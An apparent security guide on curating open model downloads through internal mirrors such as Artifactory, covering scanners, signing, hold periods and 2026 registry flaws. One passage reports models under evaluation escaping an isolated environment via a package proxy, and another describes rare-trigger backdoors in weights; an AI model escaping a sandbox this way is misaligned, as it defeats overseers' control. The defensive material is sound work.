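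The mirror's log records which account or machine downloaded which model. JFrog's command-line tool can also attach a list of downloaded files, with checksums, to the record of a software build. Administrators caught by the fake Qwen2 repositories could have used such a log to list the affected machines in minutes instead of searching every server. The log doesn't record every load, because a client that pins a commit hash and already has the files sends no request.

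Finally, a mirror gives administrators one place to withdraw a model. Deleting or blocking the model there stops new downloads everywhere, but copies remain on people's machines. If the mirror responds that a repository doesn't exist, the client treats this much like a network fault and loads the last version it downloaded, even when the user requests the model by branch name. The user may see no error. To withdraw a malicious model, administrators therefore need to clear the local caches too, and the log shows which machines to check.

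### Local, remote and virtual repositories

Artifactory has different repository types for models from different sources. A local repository holds what the organisation uploads, such as its own fine-tuned models or copies that someone has checked. A remote repository is the pull-through cache, and nobody can upload to it. JFrog says a remote repository is a proxy and not a mirror because it fetches nothing in advance, but "mirror" is commonly used more broadly. A virtual repository combines other repositories behind one address, so developers need only one setting.

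A curated registry can be as simple as a local repository and a rule that production systems pull models only from it. Its administrators should withhold permission to overwrite models. If a user who has it uploads a model again under the same version name, Artifactory replaces the earlier files and can no longer retrieve them. Without that permission, the upload fails.

Virtual repositories can create name collisions. Suppose a company stores its own model as `acme/fraud-model` in a local repository and uses a virtual repository to combine it with the public hub. If the company never registered the account `acme` on Hugging Face, a stranger can register it and publish a model with the same name. A request for `acme/fraud-model` then matches both models, and a program that doesn't specify a commit hash could get the stranger's.

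Artifactory has a setting called Priority Resolution that makes it prefer internal models over public ones with the same name. When an administrator sets it on the local repository, Artifactory looks there first and ignores the public model if it finds an internal one. If it finds nothing, it searches the other repositories. So if somebody deletes or renames the internal model, programs that still request the old name can receive a public model instead. A filter on the remote repository that excludes everything under `acme` prevents this by making the request fail. Registering the account name on Hugging Face also protects machines that don't use the mirror.

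Through a virtual repository, Artifactory supports only `snapshot_download`, which fetches a complete model repository at once, and not the file-by-file requests that `from_pretrained` makes. A program therefore has to download the folder first and then load the model from disk. Versions of `diffusers` before 0.38.0 skipped their check for untrusted code when loading a model this way, so teams should upgrade that library before switching to a virtual repository.

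### Does a proxy for Xet ever hold a whole file?

Hugging Face used to store each large file as one object using Git LFS. It has moved to Xet, which splits files into chunks and saves space by storing each distinct chunk once. Fine-tuned versions of the same model have many chunks in common. According to Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub*, a chunk is about 64 kilobytes, and Xet packs chunks into blocks of about 64 megabytes, called xorbs.

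To download a file, the client now first gets a short-lived token and the address of a storage server from the hub, as Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* describes. It sends that server the file's hash and gets back an ordered list of chunk ranges with download links. The client fetches the ranges, decompresses them and joins them together, and Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires it to reject pieces of the wrong length. It can also check the finished file against its hash, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains. A complete file doesn't have to exist until the client has assembled it on its own disk.

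The client connects to whatever storage address the reply contains. If a mirror passed on Hugging Face's reply unchanged, the client would get the configuration through the mirror but download the weights directly from Hugging Face's storage. A mirror that supports Xet therefore has to put its own address in the reply and answer the later requests itself.

JFrog added this to its remote repositories as an option that administrators switch on. It says that Artifactory stores the ranges that clients request, not complete xorbs. If a client with no saved chunks downloads a whole file, every piece passes through Artifactory, so the cache holds everything needed to rebuild it. But clients keep up to ten gigabytes of chunks from earlier downloads and need not request them again, so chunks that a laptop fetched before the company installed its mirror may never reach the cache. The cache may also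 miss pieces because clients can request only part of a file, which IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification of the protocol, presents as one of its advantages.

A mirror that receives a model file in pieces would also need the whole file to scan it with Xray. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Xray recognises a model file by its binary header and its extension. A range of chunks has no extension and may start in the middle of a file, so Xray would have to scan either a rebuilt file or a second, complete copy. JFrog says that Xray analyses the model files stored in Artifactory, which fits either method, but it doesn't explain how Xray reads a file that arrived in ranges.

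Xray may not need the cached copy. It scans public models every few hours and adds the findings to a database of known malicious models, so Artifactory could refuse a model by its identity. This works however the files are stored, but only if the hub's copy has already been scanned, and a model published an hour ago may not have been.

The public documentation doesn't show whether an Artifactory cache with Xet switched on ever assembles and scans the file it delivers. This matters most for pickles and GGUF files. Configuration and Python files are normally small enough to stay in Git and be transferred whole, but a GGUF file's chat template is inside the large file that Xet splits up.

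An organisation can avoid the uncertainty by leaving the option off. Hugging Face runs a bridge for older clients that offers each large file under a single link, and a mirror that uses it receives the whole file. This is slower, as JFrog reports repeat downloads up to 3.7 times faster with Xet, and without add-ons the Python client won't download single files above 50 gigabytes by the ordinary route. A curated registry avoids the problem if someone downloads the complete model to a staging machine, records its digests, scans it there and uploads it to a local repository.

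### Other products

Sonatype's Nexus Repository works much like Artifactory, with different names. Its hosted, proxy and group repositories correspond to local, remote and virtual ones.

Cloudsmith is a cloud service, so the customer doesn't run the server. Its model registry, announced in September 2025, can act as a proxy for the Hugging Face hub and apply the customer's policies before a model reaches a developer. It handles models and datasets but not Spaces. In 2026, Hugging Face was also developing its own self-hosted proxy and cache, called Model Gateway.

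Many companies keep models in cloud storage or in their development platform's registry. The scanner in Palo Alto Networks' *Model Security Adds Support for Two New Model Sources* reads from Amazon, Google and Microsoft storage and from GitLab's model registry as well as Artifactory. A storage bucket is a basic curated registry, because it fetches nothing from the hub by itself and holds only the models that a person or script has copied into it. It doesn't answer the requests that `from_pretrained` sends, so programs have to copy the files to disk and load them from a folder. In a cloud provider's catalogue of public models, by contrast, the provider decides what to include and may fetch from the hub when a customer deploys a model, as Vertex AI did in the takeover tests.

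Another option is to put the weights inside a container image, the package in which companies commonly ship server software. The image's digest then covers the model, the loading library and everything else in the image, and existing image registries can store the image. Hugging Face's catalogue for Dell servers is moving from images that contain the weights to images that download them from the hub when the container starts. The digest doesn't cover weights downloaded this way, so a company that pins one of the newer images can still get different model files from one start to the next unless it also pins the model.

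### Making the mirror the only way in

`HF_ENDPOINT` sets only a default address, and any program can use another. The client's download function accepts an `endpoint` argument that overrides the variable. A new container may lack the variable, and the program's output may not show that it is missing. Browsers, Git and other download tools do not normally read it. Code inside a malicious model can ignore it and open its own connections.

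If the mirror is down, the Python client uses its local copy or stops with an error rather than switching to the public hub.

Users can bypass an internal mirror unless the network blocks direct connections to the hub, and blocking `huggingface.co` alone is not enough. In *Download via Xet*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user behind a company firewall found that downloads moved to other domains. A reply from July 2026 quotes Hugging Face's official list of nine hostnames for storage, delivery and the site itself. If a firewall allows only the main hostname, small files may download while the weights fail. Blocking only that hostname stops an ordinary download at the first step, but the storage servers remain reachable to anyone with a working link. Disabling Xet doesn't keep traffic on one host either.

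Hugging Face also changes the list, and removed several older hostnames from it on 16 July 2026. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* includes one of the removed names, `cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co`, and every address under `cloudfront.net`. That domain belongs to Amazon's content delivery network, which serves many unrelated customers, so a firewall with that rule allows much more than model downloads.

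A list of forbidden hosts is therefore hard to maintain, and would need entries for ModelScope, Ollama, Kaggle and GitHub too. It is simpler to block all outgoing traffic from the machines that load models, except to the mirror and whatever else they need. Then only the mirror needs a list of Hugging Face's hostnames, and one team can keep it up to date. A quick test is to try downloading a small public model directly from the hub on a production server with the override in place. If the download succeeds, the server can bypass the mirror. Servers that already have their models can also run with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`, which, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, stops all of the library's calls to the hub, though this too is only a setting and does not restrict other software.

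Developers' laptops are harder to cut off from public hubs, because people need the web. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a partial solution for customers on the Enterprise Plus plan. The customer registers its network's IP addresses, and once Hugging Face has verified them, anyone visiting the site from those addresses has to log in as a member of the customer's organisation. The customer can then block repository types, accounts or individual repositories, and list exceptions. Even without a mirror, it could block all models except those it has approved. But the rules apply to repositories rather than commits, so the publisher of an approved model can still change its files. The rules also cover only Hugging Face, and they don't affect a laptop on a home connection unless its traffic goes through the customer's network.

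## What does approving a model for the mirror establish?

Once an organisation's systems can download only from a curated registry, the people who admit models to it decide what those systems load. Before admitting a model, they can learn a good deal about its files but much less about how it will behave. *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025), a guide published by HiddenLayer, describes a minimal process. A data scientist requests a model through a form on GitHub, which starts an automatic scan. A script copies the model to approved storage if it passes, and a person reviews it if it fails. The organisation also blocks access to Hugging Face's API so that nobody can skip the form.

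A more careful process has more steps, and their order matters because some checks stop working once another step has changed the files.

### One model from request to withdrawal

Suppose an engineer asks for `example-lab/ticket-sorter`, an invented model that sorts customer messages. Its repository holds a configuration, a tokenizer, weights in a pickle file and one Python file.

1. The intake script asks the hub which commit `main` points to and records the hash. This fixes the version under review but doesn't identify its author.
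2. The script copies the whole repository at that commit to quarantine, a store that developers and production servers can't read. The publisher can no longer change what the reviewers see.
3. If the publisher signed the model, the script checks the signature now, while the copy is complete. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, for example, asks users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file before they verify a Granite model, and later steps may do all three.
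4. The script lists the files and looks in `config.json` for entries that name Python files or other repositories. The list shows what could run during loading, including code stored elsewhere.
5. A reviewer reads the Python file and the chat template, or refuses the model. A careful reading is good evidence about short, plain code and weaker evidence about long code.
6. A scanner examines the pickle. A clean result means only that this scanner, with its current rules, recognised nothing bad.
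7. An isolated machine converts the weights to safetensors, so the admitted weight file can't run code when someone opens it.
8. The script computes a digest of every file in the final set and stores them beside the digests of the originals. Anyone can later show that a copy has exactly the same bytes.
9. The organisation signs the list of digests with its own key, which records that its intake team approved these files.
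10. When a hold period ends, the script asks the hub whether the repository still exists, scans again and admits the model. Without that question it could admit a model that the hub had removed on the third day, because the quarantined copy survives a takedown.
11. The script scans admitted models again whenever the scanner gets new rules.
12. If the model turns out to be bad, administrators delete it from the registry and from local caches. A public warning will usually give the digest of the original file. The converted file has a different one, so the team can recognise its copy only if it kept both.

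Registries can automate much of this. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* offers ready-made rules, one of which quarantines every model that a Hugging Face scanner has marked as unsafe. The rule is easy to run, but it depends on the hub's scan results being useful. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files with a result from the site's pickle scan, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. Blocking only "unsafe" files would stop about 0.2% of those with a result, while also blocking "caution" would stop about a third, including some from NVIDIA. Models from other sites may have no scan result to reuse, since *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the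 only hub it examined with active, documented scanning.

Cloudsmith also suggests a list of trusted publishers, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft, whose models skip all later rules. This saves time, but if an intruder got into one of those accounts, any model they uploaded would go straight to "available". It would be safer to let trusted publishers skip human review but still apply the file-format rule and the scan, which take seconds.

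### How good are the scanners?

Most pickle scanners check the functions a file imports against a list. ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions, while Trail of Bits' Fickling uses a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two and gives an intermediate rating to functions on neither list. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does, so it needs its own sandbox. PyTorch's restricted loader, `weights_only`, can also serve as a scanner if a team treats a refusal to load a file as a warning.

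Three research teams have recently tested model scanners. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, ran four scanners on 133 test files built around functions that attackers could abuse. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, inserted malicious code into 1,000 real models in three ways and compared the resulting 3,000 files with 3,000 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues tested their own scanner, DITTO, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models they had collected.

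| Test | Scanner | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | Protect AI's online scanner | 11% | Not tested |
| | PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's pickle scanner | None or almost none | Not tested |
| Pradhan and colleagues, July 2026 | PickleScan | 0% | 0% |
| | ModelScan | 0% | 0% |
| | Fickling | 100% | 94% |
| | PyTorch `weights_only` | 68% | 1.8% |
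| | ModelTracer | 89% | 0% |
| Qin and colleagues, October 2026 | PickleScan | 100% | 28.7% |
| | ModelScan | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| | Fickling | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 100% | 0.7% |

PickleScan detected no attacks in one test and every attack in another, probably because the teams counted its "suspicious" verdict differently. Qin and colleagues describe it flagging a malicious file because of an unknown import, and they count that as a detection, along with all the harmless files it flagged for the same reason. Pradhan and colleagues seem to have counted only firm verdicts. When they uploaded samples of their attacks to Hugging Face, the site's version of PickleScan marked two of the three types as suspicious, and the other four scanners there flagged none. An organisation that uses PickleScan therefore has to decide whether to block "suspicious" files, which would mean rejecting some harmless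 ones, or allow them and risk admitting malicious ones.

The figures also depend on how each team chose its files. Pradhan and colleagues made their 3,000 malicious files from three attack designs with about 20 payloads each, so the percentages describe a few designs repeated many times. Their harmless models were ones that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, which understates PickleScan's false-alarm rate. `weights_only` stopped all 2,000 files of two designs but only 39 of the 1,000 files of the third. The third design works only if the user has installed a package supplied by the attacker, so reviewers should treat a `requirements.txt` file in a model repository as code. This is practical because only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories had one.

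Vendors have also made repairs since August 2025. Protect AI accepted some of the findings that Liu and colleagues reported and upgraded its scanner, so the 11 per cent figure is out of date. Their broader results may stay relevant for longer. They found 22 file layouts from which common machine-learning libraries will load a pickle, and the best scanner handled only three, some of them partially. They also made nine files that caused scanner errors, and seven of these got past all four scanners. An intake script should therefore treat a crashed or unfinished scan as a failure. In Qin and colleagues' test, ModelScan could process only 833 of the 1,051 models. It wrongly passed seven malicious models, and its error rate implies that it couldn't read about nine more. A script that admitted every model that didn't raise an alarm would have let in about 16 of the 92 malicious models.

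DITTO follows the pickle's instructions one by one without carrying out the dangerous calls, then uses a language model to judge what the calls are for. The other three scanners all flagged a YOLO object-detection model because it uses a general-purpose Python function that attackers also favour. DITTO found that the model uses the function only to look up one of its own parts, and passed it. This analysis takes about four seconds per model instead of a fifth of a second, and the result depends on the language model. DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious models with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but missed 24 with GPT-4.1-nano. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, so the 100 per cent result needs independent confirmation.

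False alarms matter more in a company than in these tests because malicious models are much rarer there. If a company takes in 1,000 pickle models a year and one is malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms and PickleScan about 287. A reviewer who opens 287 harmless files to find a single malicious one will soon stop reading carefully. Fickling would flag nearly all 1,000, so using it as a gate would be much the same as banning pickle.

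All these rates concern pickle files alone. A clean result is no evidence about the Python files, the configuration or the chat template.

### Converting the weights

A ban on pickle is less restrictive than it used to be. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular recent repositories, or 9.3 per cent, and some of those may offer safetensors as well. But the repositories that still use pickle include widely used models, one of them from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month. An organisation can keep the ban and still use such models by converting them. A script loads the pickle, extracts the tensors and writes them to a safetensors file, and the registry admits only that file.

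Because the script loads the pickle, it needs the same isolation as any other untrusted load. It should try PyTorch's restricted loader first. That loader accepted 2,946 of the 3,000 harmless models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, but it refused 219 of 1,496 models in an earlier test they cite. Some publishers save whole Python objects instead of plain tensors, and many of those models need functions that a restricted loader blocks. PickleBall, a research loader with permissions tailored to each library, failed on 36 of 51 YOLO models for this reason. For such a model, the intake team can ask the publisher for a safetensors version, run the full loader in a sandbox, or reject the model.

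Converting a model doesn't show that the original was harmless. If the sandbox ran hostile code, that code may have altered the weights before the script saved them, which would leave a file that is safe to load but has the wrong weights. If the restricted loader refuses a pickle and nobody can explain why, it is better to reject the model than to force the conversion.

### What a signature shows

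A signature ties a set of files to whoever holds a key. For models, the main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher's software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The software then signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. The recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate, recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed.

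Signing one manifest for the whole model also prevents someone from mixing files from different versions. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine the newest weights with an old configuration that had a known fault, and every signature would still be valid.

A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that issues a short-lived certificate for a login, such as an email address, so publishers have no long-term key to protect. It also records each signing in a public log.

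The recipient has to know whose signature to expect. The people behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed their files with a valid signature, but it would have named them instead of OpenAI. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, therefore tells recipients to decide which signers they trust before checking any signature. It also states that signing completely removes the risk of a hub altering a model, which holds if the recipient refuses unsigned models and learned the signer's identity from somewhere other than the hub. Under those conditions, a signature would have exposed any change the July 2026 intruders made to a signed model on Hugging Face.

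The protection is weaker when the hub signs for its users. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes such an experiment on Kaggle. When a user uploads a model, Kaggle confirms to Sigstore that the user has logged in, signs the model in the user's name and shows the signing status on the model's page. This is probably attractive because publishers have nothing extra to do. But the signature is then only as secure as the hub's accounts. Someone who controlled the login system could sign as anybody, although Sigstore's log would keep a record. If a hub tied signatures to account names and let strangers register deleted names, a stranger could also sign under the old owner's name.

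Few models carry signatures so far:

- NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM signs its Granite models on Hugging Face, starting with version 4.0. It still calls the feature experimental. From version 5.0 users verify against a certificate instead of a Sigstore login, so an intake script written for the older models needs changing.
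- Kaggle's upload library now generates a signature, and Kaggle verifies it, as Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explained in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026).
- Hugging Face marks commits as verified if the publisher signs them with a personal key, a general Git feature described in Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*.

In July 2026 Maruseac still described signature checks before loading as a future possibility for PyTorch and other frameworks, and he named Ollama among the tools that could add them. Most models that reach an intake team will therefore have no publisher's signature, only the team's own. CoSAI advises checking that signature as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory. A server that checks only at download will miss any later change to the model on its own disk.

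Any change to the files, including conversion to safetensors, breaks the publisher's signature. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the change adds a new signature and keeps the link to the old one. A signed statement can also record facts about a model, such as the data it came from or its score on a test, so an intake team could sign the name of its scanner and the date of the scan. The current format holds one statement per file, so a model with a long history could collect dozens of files. The foundation is working on a single file to hold all the statements. One proposal puts each signature on its own line, but Maruseac points out that someone could then delete a line.

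None of these signatures shows that a model is harmless, accurate or fair. If the signer made a false statement, the signature proves who made it, so recipients can stop trusting that signer.

### What would a week's wait have stopped?

A hold period gives other people time to find a bad model before the organisation admits it. Most of the evidence for waiting comes from ordinary software packages. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other JavaScript packages that together have more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were public for about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites this attack to explain why Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days by default. It also cites a review of 21 incidents since 2018, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious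 releases. William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week, a count that appears in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

For model hubs there are only a few cases with usable dates:

| Case | Time in public | Effect of a seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, May 2026 | About 18 hours | Stops it |
| Six linked repositories, uploaded 24 April 2026 | 13 days, until HiddenLayer's report on 7 May | Misses them, since the hold ends on 1 May |
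| Fake Qwen2 models, from September 2026 | Not known exactly; the campaign lasted weeks | Probably misses the earliest |
| Mir2k's hostile templates, 26 November 2026 | Three days at most | Stops them if the clock starts at the commit |

VPN Central's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo on Hugging Face Delivered Windows Infostealer* reports that the hub disabled the repository after 18 hours, while heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the repository took 18 hours to reach the top of the trending list. Either way, a one-week hold would have been more than long enough. A 14-day hold on the six linked repositories would have ended on 8 May, one day after HiddenLayer published its findings, so it would only just have worked.

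These cases are too few to give a success rate, and they include only attacks that somebody found. A malicious model that nobody has noticed would also pass any hold.

The Mir2k case also shows when a hold should start. A seven-day hold counted from the creation of the repositories on 22 November would have ended on 29 November. The models were gone by that day, but a slightly slower response would have let them into the mirror. A hold counted from the commit that added the hostile templates would have lasted until 3 December. Counting from the moment the mirror first copied the commit is safer still, because the person who makes a Git commit supplies its dates.

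A rule against unreviewed Python files would have sent the impostor, its six relatives and the Qwen2 fakes to a reviewer on the first day, without a hold. The hold helps most with models such as Mir2k's, where a reviewer had to notice the danger in a template.

GitHub lists attacks that waiting does little to stop, such as dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer and compromised build systems. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds ordinary programming errors, which get through any waiting period because nobody planted them. Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot's default wait applies only to updates that don't fix a security problem, and a registry needs a similar exception for fixes such as a corrected chat template that a reviewer has compared with the old one.

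The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing a new release depend on others to install the bad version first and get hacked. If everyone waited, it argues, nobody would be left to raise the alarm. It proposes that the public index hold back every new release while scanners and volunteers examine it, as Debian does for two to ten days with its Linux packages. It also notes that a single careless install outside the project's settings defeats a private waiting period.

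That last problem is smaller for an organisation whose servers can reach only the mirror. The moral objection has some force, but it depends on victims being the ones who detect attacks. In the hub cases, security researchers reported the attacks, and a scan like Düzgün's search of all public models on Hugging Face finds a bad file whether or not anyone has downloaded it. Waiting does rely on other people's losses when the harm appears only in use. A queue run by Hugging Face would be fairer and would protect people who have no mirror. The site already scans every commit, but it serves the files immediately.

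### Backdoors in the weights

Suppose the people who trained the ticket sorter taught it to mark any message containing a certain rare phrase as resolved. The repository's file list would look normal, and the scanner would find nothing because the weights contain no code. Conversion would copy the harmful weights exactly, and a valid signature would confirm that the publisher released them.

Maruseac said in the OpenSSF interview that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that people find out only when they run it. This is an expert's judgement, not a test result, and it may be too absolute, since researchers are working on ways to find planted behaviour, such as searching for phrases that change a model's answers or examining its internal activity. But the scanners in the three studies look only for code, and neither Pearcy's process nor Cloudsmith's rules include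 a step for backdoors, so passing these checks doesn't show whether a model has one.

Running the model on test messages can show that it is bad at its job, and may find a backdoor with a common trigger, but is unlikely to find one with a rare trigger. If 1,000 messages all get correct answers, the usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar messages. That limit does not cover messages containing the attacker's phrase, which can be one that no tester would think to try and no customer would type by accident.

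CoSAI recommends continuous monitoring after deployment because failures in AI systems are often subtle and the systems can give different answers to the same input. At intake, the decision depends mostly on who trained the model. A signature helps by showing that nobody has altered the files since signing, but it doesn't cover what happened earlier. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by changing a saved checkpoint. A company that signed the finished model would have signed the sabotaged version. CoSAI therefore wants publishers to sign as soon as training ends and to attach signed records of the data and earlier models used to make the model.

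With such records, an organisation that learns of a poisoned dataset could look up every model trained on it. The foundation's GUAC tool collects signed records and supports this kind of search. It can find only what publishers have recorded, and Maruseac says the goal of complete records for every dataset and model may be years away.

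## How can the mirror itself be attacked?

All of an organisation's systems get their models from the mirror, so anyone who controls it can supply models to all of those systems. An attacker with administrator rights can replace the files of an approved model, and each server that downloads it afterwards will load the replacement. The intake team's checks don't help, because the team examined the original files. A pinned commit hash doesn't help either, because the Python client doesn't check the files against it.

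The server that hosts the mirror usually also holds the company's software packages and container images, so an attacker who takes it over gets those too. Fastly, a content delivery company, reports in its analysis *CVE-2026-82329* that an attacker who controls such a server can also read stored credentials and create users and repositories.

In August and September 2026, attackers took over a number of Artifactory servers. Accounts of these attacks describe stolen keys and planted backdoors but no replaced AI models. But any administrator can replace a stored file.

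### The Artifactory flaws of 2026

According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company fixed a group of Artifactory flaws on 27 July after OpenAI reported that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated environment through OpenAI's package proxy, a self-hosted Artifactory server. The fixed release on the newest branch was version 7.161.15. JFrog lists one Artifactory advisory for the first half of 2026 and 43 for the 32 days from 27 July to 28 August. Many of these flaws also affected much older versions, so the increase probably reflects closer scrutiny rather than worse new code. Administrators on the 7.161 branch had to upgrade four times in a month.

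The last of the 43, CVE-2026-82329, was the most serious. Rated 9.8 out of 10, it let anyone who could reach a server over the network become its administrator without an account. Default installations were vulnerable. Servers in an Artifactory cluster recognise one another by a secret called a join key, and servers without an additional key in their settings also accepted a "phantom" key, the security company watchTowr told The Hacker News (2026). JFrog's chief technology officer says the flaw is unrelated to the OpenAI episode, Forkast reports.

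JFrog had already protected its cloud service, and on 28 August it released fixed versions of the six affected release branches for customers who run their own servers: 7.111.21, 7.117.28, 7.125.20, 7.133.29, 7.146.38 and 7.161.20. It is less clear which older versions are vulnerable. JFrog's table of affected versions starts at 7.111.4, but the official record, MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), which JFrog also supplied, includes every version before 7.111.21. Bissett (2026), in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*, notes that JFrog supports a self-managed branch for only 18 months, so versions 7.104 and older get no fix. Anyone still running one of these should assume it is vulnerable and move to a supported branch.

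JFrog announced the flaw on a Friday. Fastly saw no attempts to use it that day and only a handful over the weekend. On Monday, 31 August, it counted about 75,000, nearly all from security companies. A public exploit appeared on 1 September, and the count rose to 171,000 that day and 406,000 the next. Many of these attempts targeted machines that didn't run Artifactory, so the counts don't measure how many servers were compromised. On 2 September, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies until 5 September to fix it.

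Attackers who got in created administrator tokens for themselves and used them to list users, groups and sets of credentials. A few added accounts so that they could return later. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz found that attackers had copied the system configuration and the cluster's real join key on some servers. Installing the fix doesn't undo this, because tokens that attackers have already created keep working. Fastly advises administrators of exposed servers to replace the join key, revoke every token issued since 28 August and look for unfamiliar users, repositories and settings.

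One victim was OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for running data centres. Attackers took over its server on that first Monday, three days after the fix came out, and nobody noticed until 15 September, when the server refused access to a legitimate user. Help Net Security's *OpenInfra Europe’s JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (2026) reports that the organisation told users to stop using and remove anything they had downloaded from the server between 28 August and 15 September. At the time it didn't know the full impact. If it had kept a list of the files' digests on another system, it could have limited the warning to files that differed from the list or were missing from it.

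Wiz also saw a separate series of attacks, between 15 August and 8 September, that combined two other flaws. One let strangers act as Artifactory's built-in anonymous user, even if the administrator had switched anonymous access off. The other let them gain administrator rights, in some cases within five minutes. The attackers then installed plugins that ran code on the servers, and put a custom backdoor on several of them. Administrators can search the logs for `token:anonymous`, the name under which the attackers' actions appear.

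JFrog published the second flaw on 27 July, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) credits an OpenAI researcher with finding it. The first attacks came 19 days later. CISA added the two flaws to its list on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), so an organisation that waited for the list would have acted almost four weeks after the attacks began. Many organisations were slow. Wiz estimated that 49 to 62 per cent of the Artifactory servers it could reach had at least one of the three flaws, according to TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco*.

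### Changing what the cache delivers

An attacker can also corrupt a mirror without taking it over. In June 2026, Oligo Security reported two Artifactory flaws to JFrog that let anonymous or low-privileged users change package metadata, the records that tell a client which files to fetch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Artifactory could then serve the altered records to other users from a shared cache. Oligo's examples are software packages, and Oligo doesn't mention models. JFrog's list has a related flaw, fixed on 12 August, that let someone without an account make Artifactory cache untrusted content.

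An attack on metadata leaves the stored packages unchanged, so rescanning them doesn't detect it. Some of the records that Oligo could alter also hold the keys that clients use to check signatures on JavaScript packages. A client that gets both the files and the keys from the mirror can't check either independently.

### A proxy is also a way out

A pull-through cache needs internet access, and the machines that load models need access to the cache, so an otherwise isolated machine has an indirect path to the outside world.

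In normal use the cache contacts only the hubs and package sites in its settings. Six of the 43 advisories describe flaws that weakened this limit. One flaw let repositories for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, send requests to any destination and return the response. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, says the requester might not have needed an account. Another flaw, fixed on 25 August, let anyone with permission to read a certain type of repository change where it fetched from. Administrators can close some of these routes in advance by deleting unused repository types.

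Even if the cache has no flaw, a sandboxed program can use an unfiltered one to download anything a stranger has published on the hub, and the program's requests leave the network. A sandbox that can contact only a pull-through cache therefore still has indirect internet access.

### Flaws in other registries

Google's Vertex AI has a registry for customers' own models. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a study for Unit 42, found that Google's Python library for the service could upload a customer's model to someone else's storage.

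The library first copies a model to a storage bucket, a named container for files in Google's cloud, and the registry reads it from there. If the developer hadn't named a bucket, the library made up a name from the project's identifier and region. It checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so a stranger who created the bucket first would receive the model and could replace it before Google's service read it. The stranger had about 2.5 seconds to do this, which was enough in Hadad's test. When the customer deployed the model, the replacement ran code on the serving machine and obtained a token that also gave read access to model files from other deployments.

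The attack worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet, as in a project that was new to the region. Google made the names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. Etairos.ai, a weaker source, reports in *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* that Unit 42 saw no real attacks and that Google had fixed a similar flaw in another part of Vertex AI in February. The upload flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News (2026) covered it, so a tool that matches installed software against CVE records could miss it. Teams have to check the library's version themselves, including in notebooks and build jobs. Hadad also advises them to name their own bucket.

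MLflow, an open-source platform that many data science teams use to store and track models, had two registry flaws in 2026. The first, rated 9.0, let a logged-in user overwrite other users' files because the server didn't check permissions on one of its upload routes, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*. It applied when the server handled file storage itself, and a replaced model could run code on the machine of whoever loaded it next. The second, rated 8.6, left some routes open without a login even when the administrator had switched authentication on, according to Safe Security's *CVE-2026-2652*.

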